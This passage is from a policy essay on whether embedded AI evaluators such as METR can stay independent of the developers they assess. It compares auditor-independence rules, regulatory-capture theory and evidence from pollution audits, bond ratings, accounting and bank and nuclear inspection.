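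The critics are right that METR depends on developers for access, and the same would be true of any evaluator that needs a developer's consent, even one with ample funding and no ties to the industry. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not change this, but a law giving evaluators a right of access would.

### Two rulebooks

Gyges judges METR by the standard that applies to accountants. In the United States, that standard is section 210.2-01 of title 17 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Qualifications of accountants* (2021), which requires auditors to be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". Much of its present form dates from 2000, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, issued its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. The revision dealt with investments by auditors and their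 relatives, and with jobs that either might hold at the client.

Evaluators have also written their own standard. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025, is a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page, and Bak-Coleman counts twelve member organisations. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters of the standard. AEF-1 is separate from the forum's open letter of September 2026, which cites it as an example of the terms that developers and evaluators should accept.

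| Matter | Federal rule for accountants | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| General test | Would a reasonable investor who knew all the facts think the accountant capable of impartial judgement? | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator (2.2), and the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts (2.4) |
| Shares | The firm, the people on the audit, and their spouses and dependants may hold none in the client | The evaluator discloses certain holdings, including a stake that the developer's competitor has in the evaluator (2.4(3)) |
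| Present jobs | No professional at the firm may also work for the client | The evaluator states whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor (2.4(5)) |
| Past jobs | A former employee of the client may not help to audit the period when he worked there | No specific question |
| Future jobs | A member of the audit team must generally wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client | No specific question, even about a pending offer |
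| Breach | The audit does not count, and the SEC can penalise the firm | No regulator enforces the standard |

The federal rule mostly prohibits conflicts of interest, while AEF-1 mostly asks evaluators to disclose them. The two also treat unforeseen cases differently. According to the text in Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, the specific prohibitions for accountants only illustrate the general standard, so an accountant whose situation isn't listed must still meet the reasonable-investor standard. AEF-1's general clause requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts but lets them decide what counts as one.

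### A former housemate and a job offer

Suppose Dana is evaluating a developer's new model. Years ago she shared a house with Lee, who is now an executive at the developer. The developer has offered Dana a job, and she has not yet replied.

If the accountants' rule applied to her, no specific clause would cover having shared a house with Lee. The clauses on relatives cover only spouses, parents, children and siblings. The general standard might apply, depending on how close the two still are. In 2016 the SEC made Ernst & Young pay $9.3 million over two cases in which audit partners had grown too close to executives at their clients, one through friendship and the other through a romance. So Gyges is right that friendship can disqualify an accountant, though having shared a house ten years ago probably wouldn't do so by itself.

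The job offer is more serious. Dana does not work for the developer yet, so the clause on present jobs doesn't apply. But a reasonable investor who knew about the offer would doubt that she could judge her future employer impartially. Under professional standards for audit firms, a member of the audit team who begins to discuss a job with the client has to tell her firm and leave the audit. If Dana stayed on and the SEC found out, her whole firm could lose its independence for that audit, and the client would need another audit.

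Under AEF-1, Dana can carry on. The developer doesn't control her organisation, and she can truthfully say that nobody on the evaluation also works for the developer. The general disclosure clause should lead her to mention the job offer, and a scrupulous person would also mention Lee. Once she has disclosed both, she has met the clause's requirements and can write the report.

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. It also disclosed that one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which the question did not require, and a critic learned of the conflict because METR had published it. But readers cannot tell from the disclosure what the evaluator would have written differently without the job talks, a problem METR could have avoided by removing him from the assessment.

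### The gaps that Bak-Coleman found

Dana's case combines two of the gaps Bak-Coleman identified in AEF-1. His invented example, in which an evaluator accepts a job from the company he is assessing, contains several more. The evaluator has given his shares in the company to his sister, who still works there. Their father invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. Bak-Coleman writes that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of this. The general clause would catch most of it if the evaluator were honest, but a checklist is supposed to help when people are careless or tempted.

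His criticism of the research behind AEF-1 is also fair. The document is about 19 pages long and cites 39 works, nearly all of them about AI and about a third by the people who wrote it. Medicine and academic publishing have decades of experience with conflicts of interest, and their rules are often shorter. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers them in roughly a page. *PNAS*, an American scientific journal, treats an interest as relevant if it arose within the 48 months before an author submitted a manuscript. A one-line rule like this in AEF-1 would have covered both Cunningham and Hewitt.

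Bak-Coleman also noticed that AEF-1 does not expressly stop one developer from controlling the evaluator of another. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement on that ground. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The case is unusual because an evaluator partly owned by a competitor has a reason to be too hard on the company it assesses, so OpenAI might be the one to object.

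The forum could quickly close most of these gaps by adding questions about recent employers, pending offers and close relatives. The two that would remain are the hope of future access and donors' holdings. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 cannot deal with the first, and this seems right, because no form can stop an evaluator from caring whether it will be invited back. The second problem is more practical. An evaluator can ask its donors what they own, but large foundations hold shares through funds and managers and may not know what they own from one month to the next.

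### Why the evaluators accept these ties

Defenders of such ties usually argue that few people can do the work. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, found that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI development and that the field needed more investment and professional training. Someone who understands how a developer trains its most advanced models has very likely worked at a developer or has friends who do. Excluding everyone with that background might leave evaluation to people who could not tell a serious fault from a harmless one.

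This explains why ties exist, but it does not justify how evaluators manage them now. Cardiology also has few leading experts, and many of them have taken money from drug companies. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with a relevant tie discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. METR could similarly let an evaluator who is negotiating with Anthropic explain how the company's systems work, while someone else decides what the report concludes.

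Defenders can also point out that METR discloses information its critics would not have found on their own. But METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public material to material that even colleagues cannot see, and applies them to funding and relationships with developers, among other things. There are good reasons for this, such as a donor's wish to stay anonymous. Even so, outsiders have to trust METR to have disclosed every tie that matters.

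Two other safeguards are recusal, in which a person with a conflict steps aside, and cooling-off periods, which impose a wait between working for one side and working for the other. Apollo recuses people with financial interests, and METR says it mitigates conflicts where it can. But recusal requires a replacement. An accounting firm with thousands of auditors can find one quickly. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny, so removing one full-time evaluator would have reduced the assessment team by about two fifths.

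Gyges raises staffing as a separate objection, suspecting that METR has only a few relevant employees. But the small team also makes the conflicts of interest worse. With three times as many evaluators, METR could assign people with no connection to Anthropic and keep the others as advisers. Funding to train evaluators would therefore help with independence as well as expertise.

### The complaint about effective altruism

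Some political attacks on METR concern its links to effective altruism. The movement's donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI, and Bak-Coleman describes many of the forum's members as part of a community that grew with their money. He gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the forum's members. Hedley has worked at OpenAI, a Georgetown University research centre and Longview Philanthropy, a charity that advises donors. He also co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman traces funding for the centre and the institute to effective altruists. Longview also runs pooled funds that have supported METR.

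This complaint differs from the one about dependence on developers because it implies that evaluators exaggerate the danger rather than play it down. Conflict-of-interest rules do little to prevent that bias, since they cover money, jobs and relatives. They don't, for example, bar an accountant who admires capitalism from auditing a bank.

Bass tries to join the two complaints. He argues that alarming reports advertise how powerful Anthropic's models are and prepare the way for regulation that would suit the company, so an evaluator can serve Anthropic by frightening people. This is possible, but it makes the accusation very hard to test, because Bass could say METR was protecting Anthropic if it reported that a model was safe and advertising the model if it reported that it was dangerous. METR has also published results that suit neither purpose, such as its finding that AI tools slowed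 experienced programmers down.

The autumn assessment shows why outsiders find it hard to detect bias in either direction. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or near 3. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Someone who fears a loss of control would see a doubling as a warning, while an investor considering Anthropic's shares before they went on sale to the public might have seen it as a reason to buy. Readers who distrust METR's friends or its philosophy could therefore find a motive for METR to stress the larger number.

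Using evaluators who disagree with each other would address this complaint better than forbidding more ties. In its letter, the forum asks developers to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them tell the public where their conclusions differ. Developers would then have to admit some evaluators who think the fear of catastrophe is overblown, and others who care more about harms such as discrimination or fraud. If these evaluators examined the same evidence and still agreed with METR, it would be much harder to attribute METR's conclusions to effective altruism.

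## Regulatory capture and how it could reach a private evaluator

Critics of METR often describe the danger as capture, and Bak-Coleman writes about evaluations that companies have already captured. The term comes from the study of government agencies, which can fine a company or shut it down. METR can do neither to Anthropic, so the term does not obviously apply.

### What capture means

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its best-known form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His argument starts from the state's power to compel, which no company has. An industry that can use this power may prefer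 a rule that keeps new firms out over a subsidy, because new firms would enter the market to share the subsidy.

One of his examples is the competition between railroads and trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The damage a truck does to a road does not depend on how many stations it serves. Voters put up with such rules because each loses little, while a few companies gain a lot and can easily organise. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson.

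Stigler thought that one could infer the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this, since nearly every rule benefits someone. They define capture as a consistent or repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To show it, a critic has to do three things:

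1. Give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause the move and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

One famous case that fails this test is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasters. The decision protected existing stations from competition, and scholars long considered it an example of capture. But Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report essentially no evidence of improper pressure from the stations, and say that listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

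Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't cancel them. If the same distinction holds for evaluators, one that softened a tenth of its findings might still leave the public better informed than having no evaluator. But it would do net harm if people trusted a dangerous model because of its reports.

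### Capture without bribes or job offers

An official can come to favour an industry without gaining anything from it. Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they identify with, people of higher status and people they know socially. He cites experiments in which subjects gave more money to members of their own group even when the groups were arbitrary. In the Swiss army, trainee officers trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other officers, although the army had formed the platoons at random.

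Kwak also tells a story about bank supervisors, the precedent Amodei cited for embedded evaluators. In 2010, officials setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person worked for the agency that supervised the bank and kept staff there. This is only one anecdote, but embedded evaluators will similarly share offices and colleagues with a developer.

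Information can have a similar effect when an honest agency depends on a company for facts it cannot check, or receives more technical material from the company than it can process. An evaluator inside a developer likewise relies on the developer's records and its engineers' explanations of them.

Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody could prove that shared culture determined a decision, because a person's beliefs always have other possible explanations. Cultural capture, as he describes it, also may not meet the strict definition of capture, since it can happen without anyone in the industry intending it.

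### Whether the word fits METR

METR can't be captured in Stigler's sense, because it can't keep Anthropic's competitors out of the market and Anthropic would gain no coercive power by controlling it. The definition Carpenter and Moss use also concerns regulation, and METR applies no law. "Bias" would be a more accurate word for what critics suspect.

The word "capture" will fit better as laws begin to give evaluators' findings legal force. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a law that lets the state approve up to five private organisations to assess AI systems. Passing an assessment can help a company's case in civil lawsuits, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A developer that controlled such an evaluator would control a benefit granted by the state.

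People who speak of capture in this dispute may be making any of three accusations, each of which needs different evidence. They may mean that a developer has captured its evaluator, that developers are using evaluators to capture a future regulator, or that developers are using evaluation to avoid having a regulator.

### A captured evaluator

To show that Anthropic had captured METR, a critic would need to establish what a fair report would have contained, that METR's reports repeatedly differed from this in Anthropic's favour, and that Anthropic acted to produce that difference. Drafts from before and after the company's comments would help, as would a record of which evaluators a developer invited back and after what kind of report.

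So far, critics have mostly published evidence of friendships, job talks and donors' shareholdings. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father is murdered. The quarrel is a reason to investigate the son, but he shouldn't be convicted on that alone. Anthropic's redactions are better evidence of the company's conduct, but METR announced them, so they don't show that METR's judgement had shifted.

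The need to be invited back could produce such a shift without any threat, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes. A small model makes this more precise. Let *g* be what an evaluator gains in reputation by publishing a critical report, *V* the value of its continued access to the developer, and *p* the probability that publishing will cost it that access. Its expected loss is *p* times *V*. If it cares about nothing else, it publishes when

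*g* > *pV*.

Suppose *g* is 3 and *V* is 20. These numbers and those below are invented. If *p* is 0.1, the expected loss is 2 and the evaluator publishes. If *p* is 0.25, the expected loss is 5 and it keeps quiet. It stops publishing once *p* exceeds *g*/*V*, or 0.15, so a 16% risk of losing access is enough to silence it. A developer may therefore never have to expel anyone, and outsiders can learn little from a record of never expelling evaluators.

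| Arrangement | *p* | *V* | *pV* | Does the evaluator publish if *g* = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can end access at will | 0.25 | 20 | 5 | No |
| A contract guarantees access for several years | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| The evaluator could do similar work at other developers | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Several evaluators see the same evidence | 0.10 | 20 | 2 | Yes |
| A public body appoints the evaluator | 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 | Yes |

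Guaranteed access works by lowering *p*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the two sides agree on access rights in advance and that the developer give its reasons whenever it refuses a request. But *p* will rise again as the contract nears renewal.

Using several evaluators can raise or lower *p*. Moss and Carpenter cite the game theorists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who found that dividing oversight among several regulators makes collusion harder. If three evaluators have seen the same evidence, expelling one achieves little, because the other two can still report it. Each also takes a risk by keeping quiet, since another may publish what it left out. But a developer with three evaluators can lose one and still point to the two who remain. The protection is probably strongest when the evaluators examine the same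 systems, and weak when each has its own area. Dividing scarce experts among several teams could also leave each team more dependent on the developer's explanations.

If an outside party appoints the evaluator, the developer no longer chooses who evaluates it. But the evaluator then has to please whoever appoints it, and if developers have influence over that party, the evaluator could again be under pressure to favor them.

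The model also shows that embedding carries a risk, because deeper access is worth more and the evaluator therefore has more to lose. Suppose *p* stays at 0.1 while *V* doubles from 20 to 40. The expected loss rises from 2 to 4, and an evaluator that would have published the finding now withholds it. Deeper access should also turn up more serious findings, which raises *g*. Even so, a developer that gives evaluators desks and badges but no security of tenure may, even unintentionally, make them somewhat less willing to publish.

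Nobody has measured *p* for METR. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats, which has led to calls for legal protection. A company can shut out those researchers more easily than an evaluator whose presence it has advertised.

The model is too cynical in one respect, because people who believe a system could cause a catastrophe have a reason to speak that is unrelated to reputation. It is also incomplete, since it covers only findings that an evaluator knowingly withholds. The examiner in Kwak's story may have withheld nothing and simply seen the bank as its bankers did. Guaranteed access would not prevent that, and years spent evaluating the same company could make it worse. Rotating an evaluator's staff between developers might help, although the staff would lose some of their knowledge of each company's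 systems.

### Capturing a regulator in advance

An agency can be honest and still lean towards an industry if the industry has shaped the profession that supplies the agency's experts. Moss and Carpenter call this indirect capture, and draw on the economist Luigi Zingales, who asked whether business interests influence academic economists in this way. The profession is much smaller in AI, where Kalkar and colleagues describe a pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and shares many of their ideas about which risks matter. If Congress created an AI agency next year, it would probably recruit from this pool and begin with the tests its recruits already knew.

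Companies have a large part in designing those tests. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) contrasts this with other technical fields, where manufacturers, users, officials and other experts usually agree on a standard first, and testers then check products against it. In AI the tests come first, and companies and policymakers talk about them as if they were agreed standards. Even a technical-sounding result, such as a 97% pass rate on questions about medicines, rests on someone's decisions about which questions to ask, whose safety to consider and how many wrong answers to tolerate.

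Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies gain authority by publishing tests. A developer that publishes tests for child safety or election misinformation appears to be an expert on children or elections. Because there is little agreement about which test suits which purpose, a company can also choose the tests that favor it.

A developer's priorities can then shape the law. Kalkar and colleagues object to a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, and be able to kill at least 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. A chatbot that gave fatal advice about medicines to dozens of people would not qualify. Other laws might cover that harm, but an agency built around the bill would have little reason to test for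 it.

Lawmakers' assumptions may also form long before an agency exists. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings, whose witnesses included Marcus. She found that participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and that some forms of regulation were presented as unworkable or even anti-American.

None of this yet proves capture, because the United States has no AI regulator whose decisions anyone could examine. To prove it, researchers would have to show that a regulator chose developers' methods over available alternatives, that those methods caught fewer problems, and that developers had worked for this result. They would also have to rule out the possibility that the regulator relied on companies' knowledge because it had no better source. This can happen in a complex field, and the public may still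 gain from the resulting rules. Researchers could prepare by recording who designed and paid for each test now in use.

Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to settle standards before evaluations, and to include the people AI affects as well as technical experts. They do not expect this to remove the politics, because powerful companies have also dominated the writing of ordinary standards.

### Evaluation instead of regulation

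In 1892 an American railroad president was considering whether to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised against it. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He predicted that in time it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

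Critics fear that embedded evaluators will serve AI developers in the same way. Carpenter and Moss warn against making too much of the letter, which shows what a lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted rather than how the commission behaved. But it does show that a company can have a motive to welcome oversight.

This accusation could be true even if the evaluator were not captured. An honest and competent evaluator would reassure legislators better than a discredited one, so METR could refute every charge against its staff and still help developers avoid a law. Moss and Carpenter call industry pressure to weaken or avoid regulation "corrosive capture", and think it is probably more common now than the kind Stigler described.

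Abdu and Jacobs cite Amodei's testimony to the Senate subcommittee that had also heard Marcus as an example. Amodei said the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with that for airplanes and cars, and asked for money to develop it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation, but the passage they quote doesn't quite support that, because Amodei wanted the money so that a system of testing and auditing would work. He has since proposed legislation, which also counts against their reading.

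Better evidence would be lobbying papers in which a developer cites its evaluators as a reason to reject a bill, and signs that this argument persuaded legislators. Those signs matter because a bill can fail for other reasons, such as an administration's opposition to regulating AI companies.

### Rules that favour large companies

Capture theory also gives reasons to distrust the regulation that Marcus wants. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers rushing to protect the public from AI may make capture more likely, because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials and a few firms hold most of the resources. Capture can happen without corruption. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do.

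Even a useful safety rule can reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford more easily than small ones to prove that a medicine is safe and effective, and many small American banks closed or were sold after the financial reforms of 2010 imposed expensive new requirements. If an AI law required a ten-million-dollar safety assessment, OpenAI could easily afford it, but the expense could put a start-up out of business.

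The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Illinois requires audits only of large developers, and the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would apply only to very large ones, according to Kalkar and colleagues. These exemptions protect start-ups, but the kind of rule Karpf suspects, one that suits Anthropic, could still disadvantage its large competitors.

Stigler's figures also show that large firms don't always benefit most from regulation. When the American government limited oil imports, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Even if large developers gained from an AI law, that alone would not prove capture. The law could still be worth having if it prevented enough harm to justify the loss of competition.

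Voluntary agreements also leave evaluation open to large companies' influence, because the largest developers choose both the tests and the testers. American agencies generally have to publish proposed rules and invite comments, and those affected by a rule can often challenge it in court. Moss and Carpenter count these procedures among the main defences against capture. Someone who thinks that METR and Anthropic have agreed on the wrong tests can complain to a newspaper, but has no comparable right to be heard.

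## What other industries show about auditors tied to those they audit

The critics' second claim is that dependence biases evaluators' findings. This is hard to test for AI because nobody knows what an unbiased report on Claude would have contained. It is easier to test for factory pollution, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney's emissions a few days later and compare the figures. Economists have made similar comparisons for pollution audits and bond ratings. The evidence on bank examiners and aircraft certification comes mostly from inquiries held after something went wrong.

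### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the state's pollution board. Because the court foresaw the conflict of interest, an audit firm could serve the same factory for no more than three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

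These safeguards failed. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), but taking the readings properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the board's cooperation. Their sample was all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private auditor, most of them textile plants. They left 240 under the old system and put the other 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four changes:

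1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. These back-checks came without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
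4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The engineers found 56% of readings there within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%, overstating compliance by 29 percentage points. Under the new system, auditors overstated it by about 5 points, roughly 80% less.

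The figures for soot and dust from boiler chimneys suggest that auditors made up readings just below the limit. Under the old system, they placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the permitted level. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose an unremarkable one, because a very clean result might attract as much attention as a dirty one.

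The factories under the new system also cut their pollution. When Duflo and colleagues measured both groups about six months after the last audit, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

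The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution. How the board enforced the limit probably explains this. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's power or water over 70% of the time. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor, and honest findings reduced pollution where the factory expected the board to act on them.

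### Which change made the auditors honest

The factories received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the results. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they expected some changes to fail on their own. For example, if a factory could still choose its auditor, it could look for a lenient one even when somebody else paid. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

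In Gujarat, nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the factories to which the researchers had assigned it. So the new system did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms. Gyges praises METR's professionalism but still thinks its arrangement with Anthropic is unsound. These views are consistent, since the Gujarat results show that the same auditors can report differently when their incentives change.

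The evidence for two of the changes is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so something else that changed then could have contributed. There are also tentative signs that back-checks work without the other changes. Audit firms became more accurate at factories under the old system after engineers had recently checked one of their clients there.

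The Gujarat experiment is therefore evidence for combining assignment, adequate pay and independent checking, but it does not prove that changing who pays is enough. It lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. They put the costs at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

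The pollution board was convinced, and in January 2015 it adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research.

### Who pays for bond ratings

A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid for these ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different groups.

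*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap as a natural experiment. It compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, to control for anything that affected bonds in general. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid S&P. Once issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

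The change was small for any single bond. Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. However, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to earn it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had decided that it had been too strict, its ratings should have risen more widely.

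Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers predicted default better and earlier than those paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency access to unpublished information. Defenders of embedded evaluators similarly argue that evaluators must be close to a developer to learn anything useful about it.

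Both findings could be true, since an agency could learn more from its clients and also treat them a little too kindly. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings most for weaker companies, but that does not settle the matter, because private information probably matters most for those companies. For an investor who wants to know which bonds will default, the gain in accuracy may well have outweighed the leniency.

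Evidence from the years around the 2008 financial crisis is less flattering to the agencies. An article summarised by Review of Finance found that the agencies' errors tracked their revenue, as they rated each type of bond most generously when it earned them the most. In 2005 they earned two and a half times as much from structured finance, such as bundles of mortgages, as from corporate bonds. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a single agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings of structured products judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.

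Ownership ties seem to matter as well as fees. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) studied two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which the two had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment, and Kedia and colleagues concluded that better information at Moody's could not explain it.

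### When dependence did no visible harm

Accounting offers the best evidence against the critics. After Enron collapsed, many people blamed the consulting work that accounting firms sold to the companies they audited. Arthur Andersen had earned more from Enron in 2000 for other services than for its audit. If such income corrupts auditors, those who earn more of it should be slower to criticise a client.

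In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined whether auditors of companies in financial distress had warned that the company might not survive. Such a warning can frighten off lenders, and clients badly want to avoid it. The researchers found no significant link between an auditor's non-audit fees and its willingness to give the warning. They argued that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by pleasing one client.

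Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. Fees paid to auditors for designing financial systems or for internal audit had no consistent connection with corrections. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned more about the business. But companies that paid their auditors for other, unspecified services had more, so the study does not rule out that some non-audit work compromises auditors.

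Every auditor in these studies took at least the audit fee from the client, so the studies compare auditors who depended more on their clients with auditors who depended less. The studies cannot show how an auditor with no financial tie would have behaved. They also cannot separate the effect of auditors' concern for their reputation from the effect of their fear of being sued.

The theory that reputation keeps agencies honest has a similar problem. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* explains that, under this theory, investors' trust is worth so much to a rating agency that no single fee could justify losing it. But the paper also cites several studies in which the way an agency earned its money affected its ratings. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices, yet the old system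 there produced false reports on a huge scale. They think reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but recent American history suggested to them that even there it is not enough without regulatory oversight.

### Bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's team to resident bank examiners in October 2026, a precedent Amodei had cited the month before. The physical arrangements are similar. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, work at the largest American banks year-round.

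Bank regulators are in a very different legal position. Gyges replied to Amodei that they work for the government and will send bankers to prison. This is slightly too strong, since only a court can imprison anyone, but obstructing a bank examination is a federal crime. Regulators can also fine a bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its executives.

Nuclear power is an even closer precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors permanently at American nuclear plants. Its rules require a plant to give them a free office and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is almost exactly the access Altman and Amodei promised evaluators. The plant's staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming.

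| | Bank examiner | Nuclear resident inspector | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to enter | Federal law | Federal regulation | Anthropic's consent |
| Power to act | The agency can fine the bank, order changes and remove executives | The agency can fine the plant or order it to shut down | None beyond publishing its findings |
| Pay | A public agency, which charges banks compulsory fees | A public agency, which charges plants compulsory fees | METR, which relies mainly on donors and takes free tokens from developers |
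| Rotation | The OCC generally moves its lead examiners at large banks after five years | No more than seven years at one plant | No legal limit |
| Right to stay | The bank cannot remove them | The plant cannot remove them | Anthropic can end the arrangement |
| Publication | Findings are mostly confidential | Most inspection reports are public | METR publishes, but Anthropic can redact |

Bank regulation shows that taking money from an overseen company need not be a problem in itself. Fees from national banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), but the OCC sets the fees, and a bank cannot withhold payment over a bad report. The fees became a problem when banks could choose their regulator. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide was close to collapse within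 months, and Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010.

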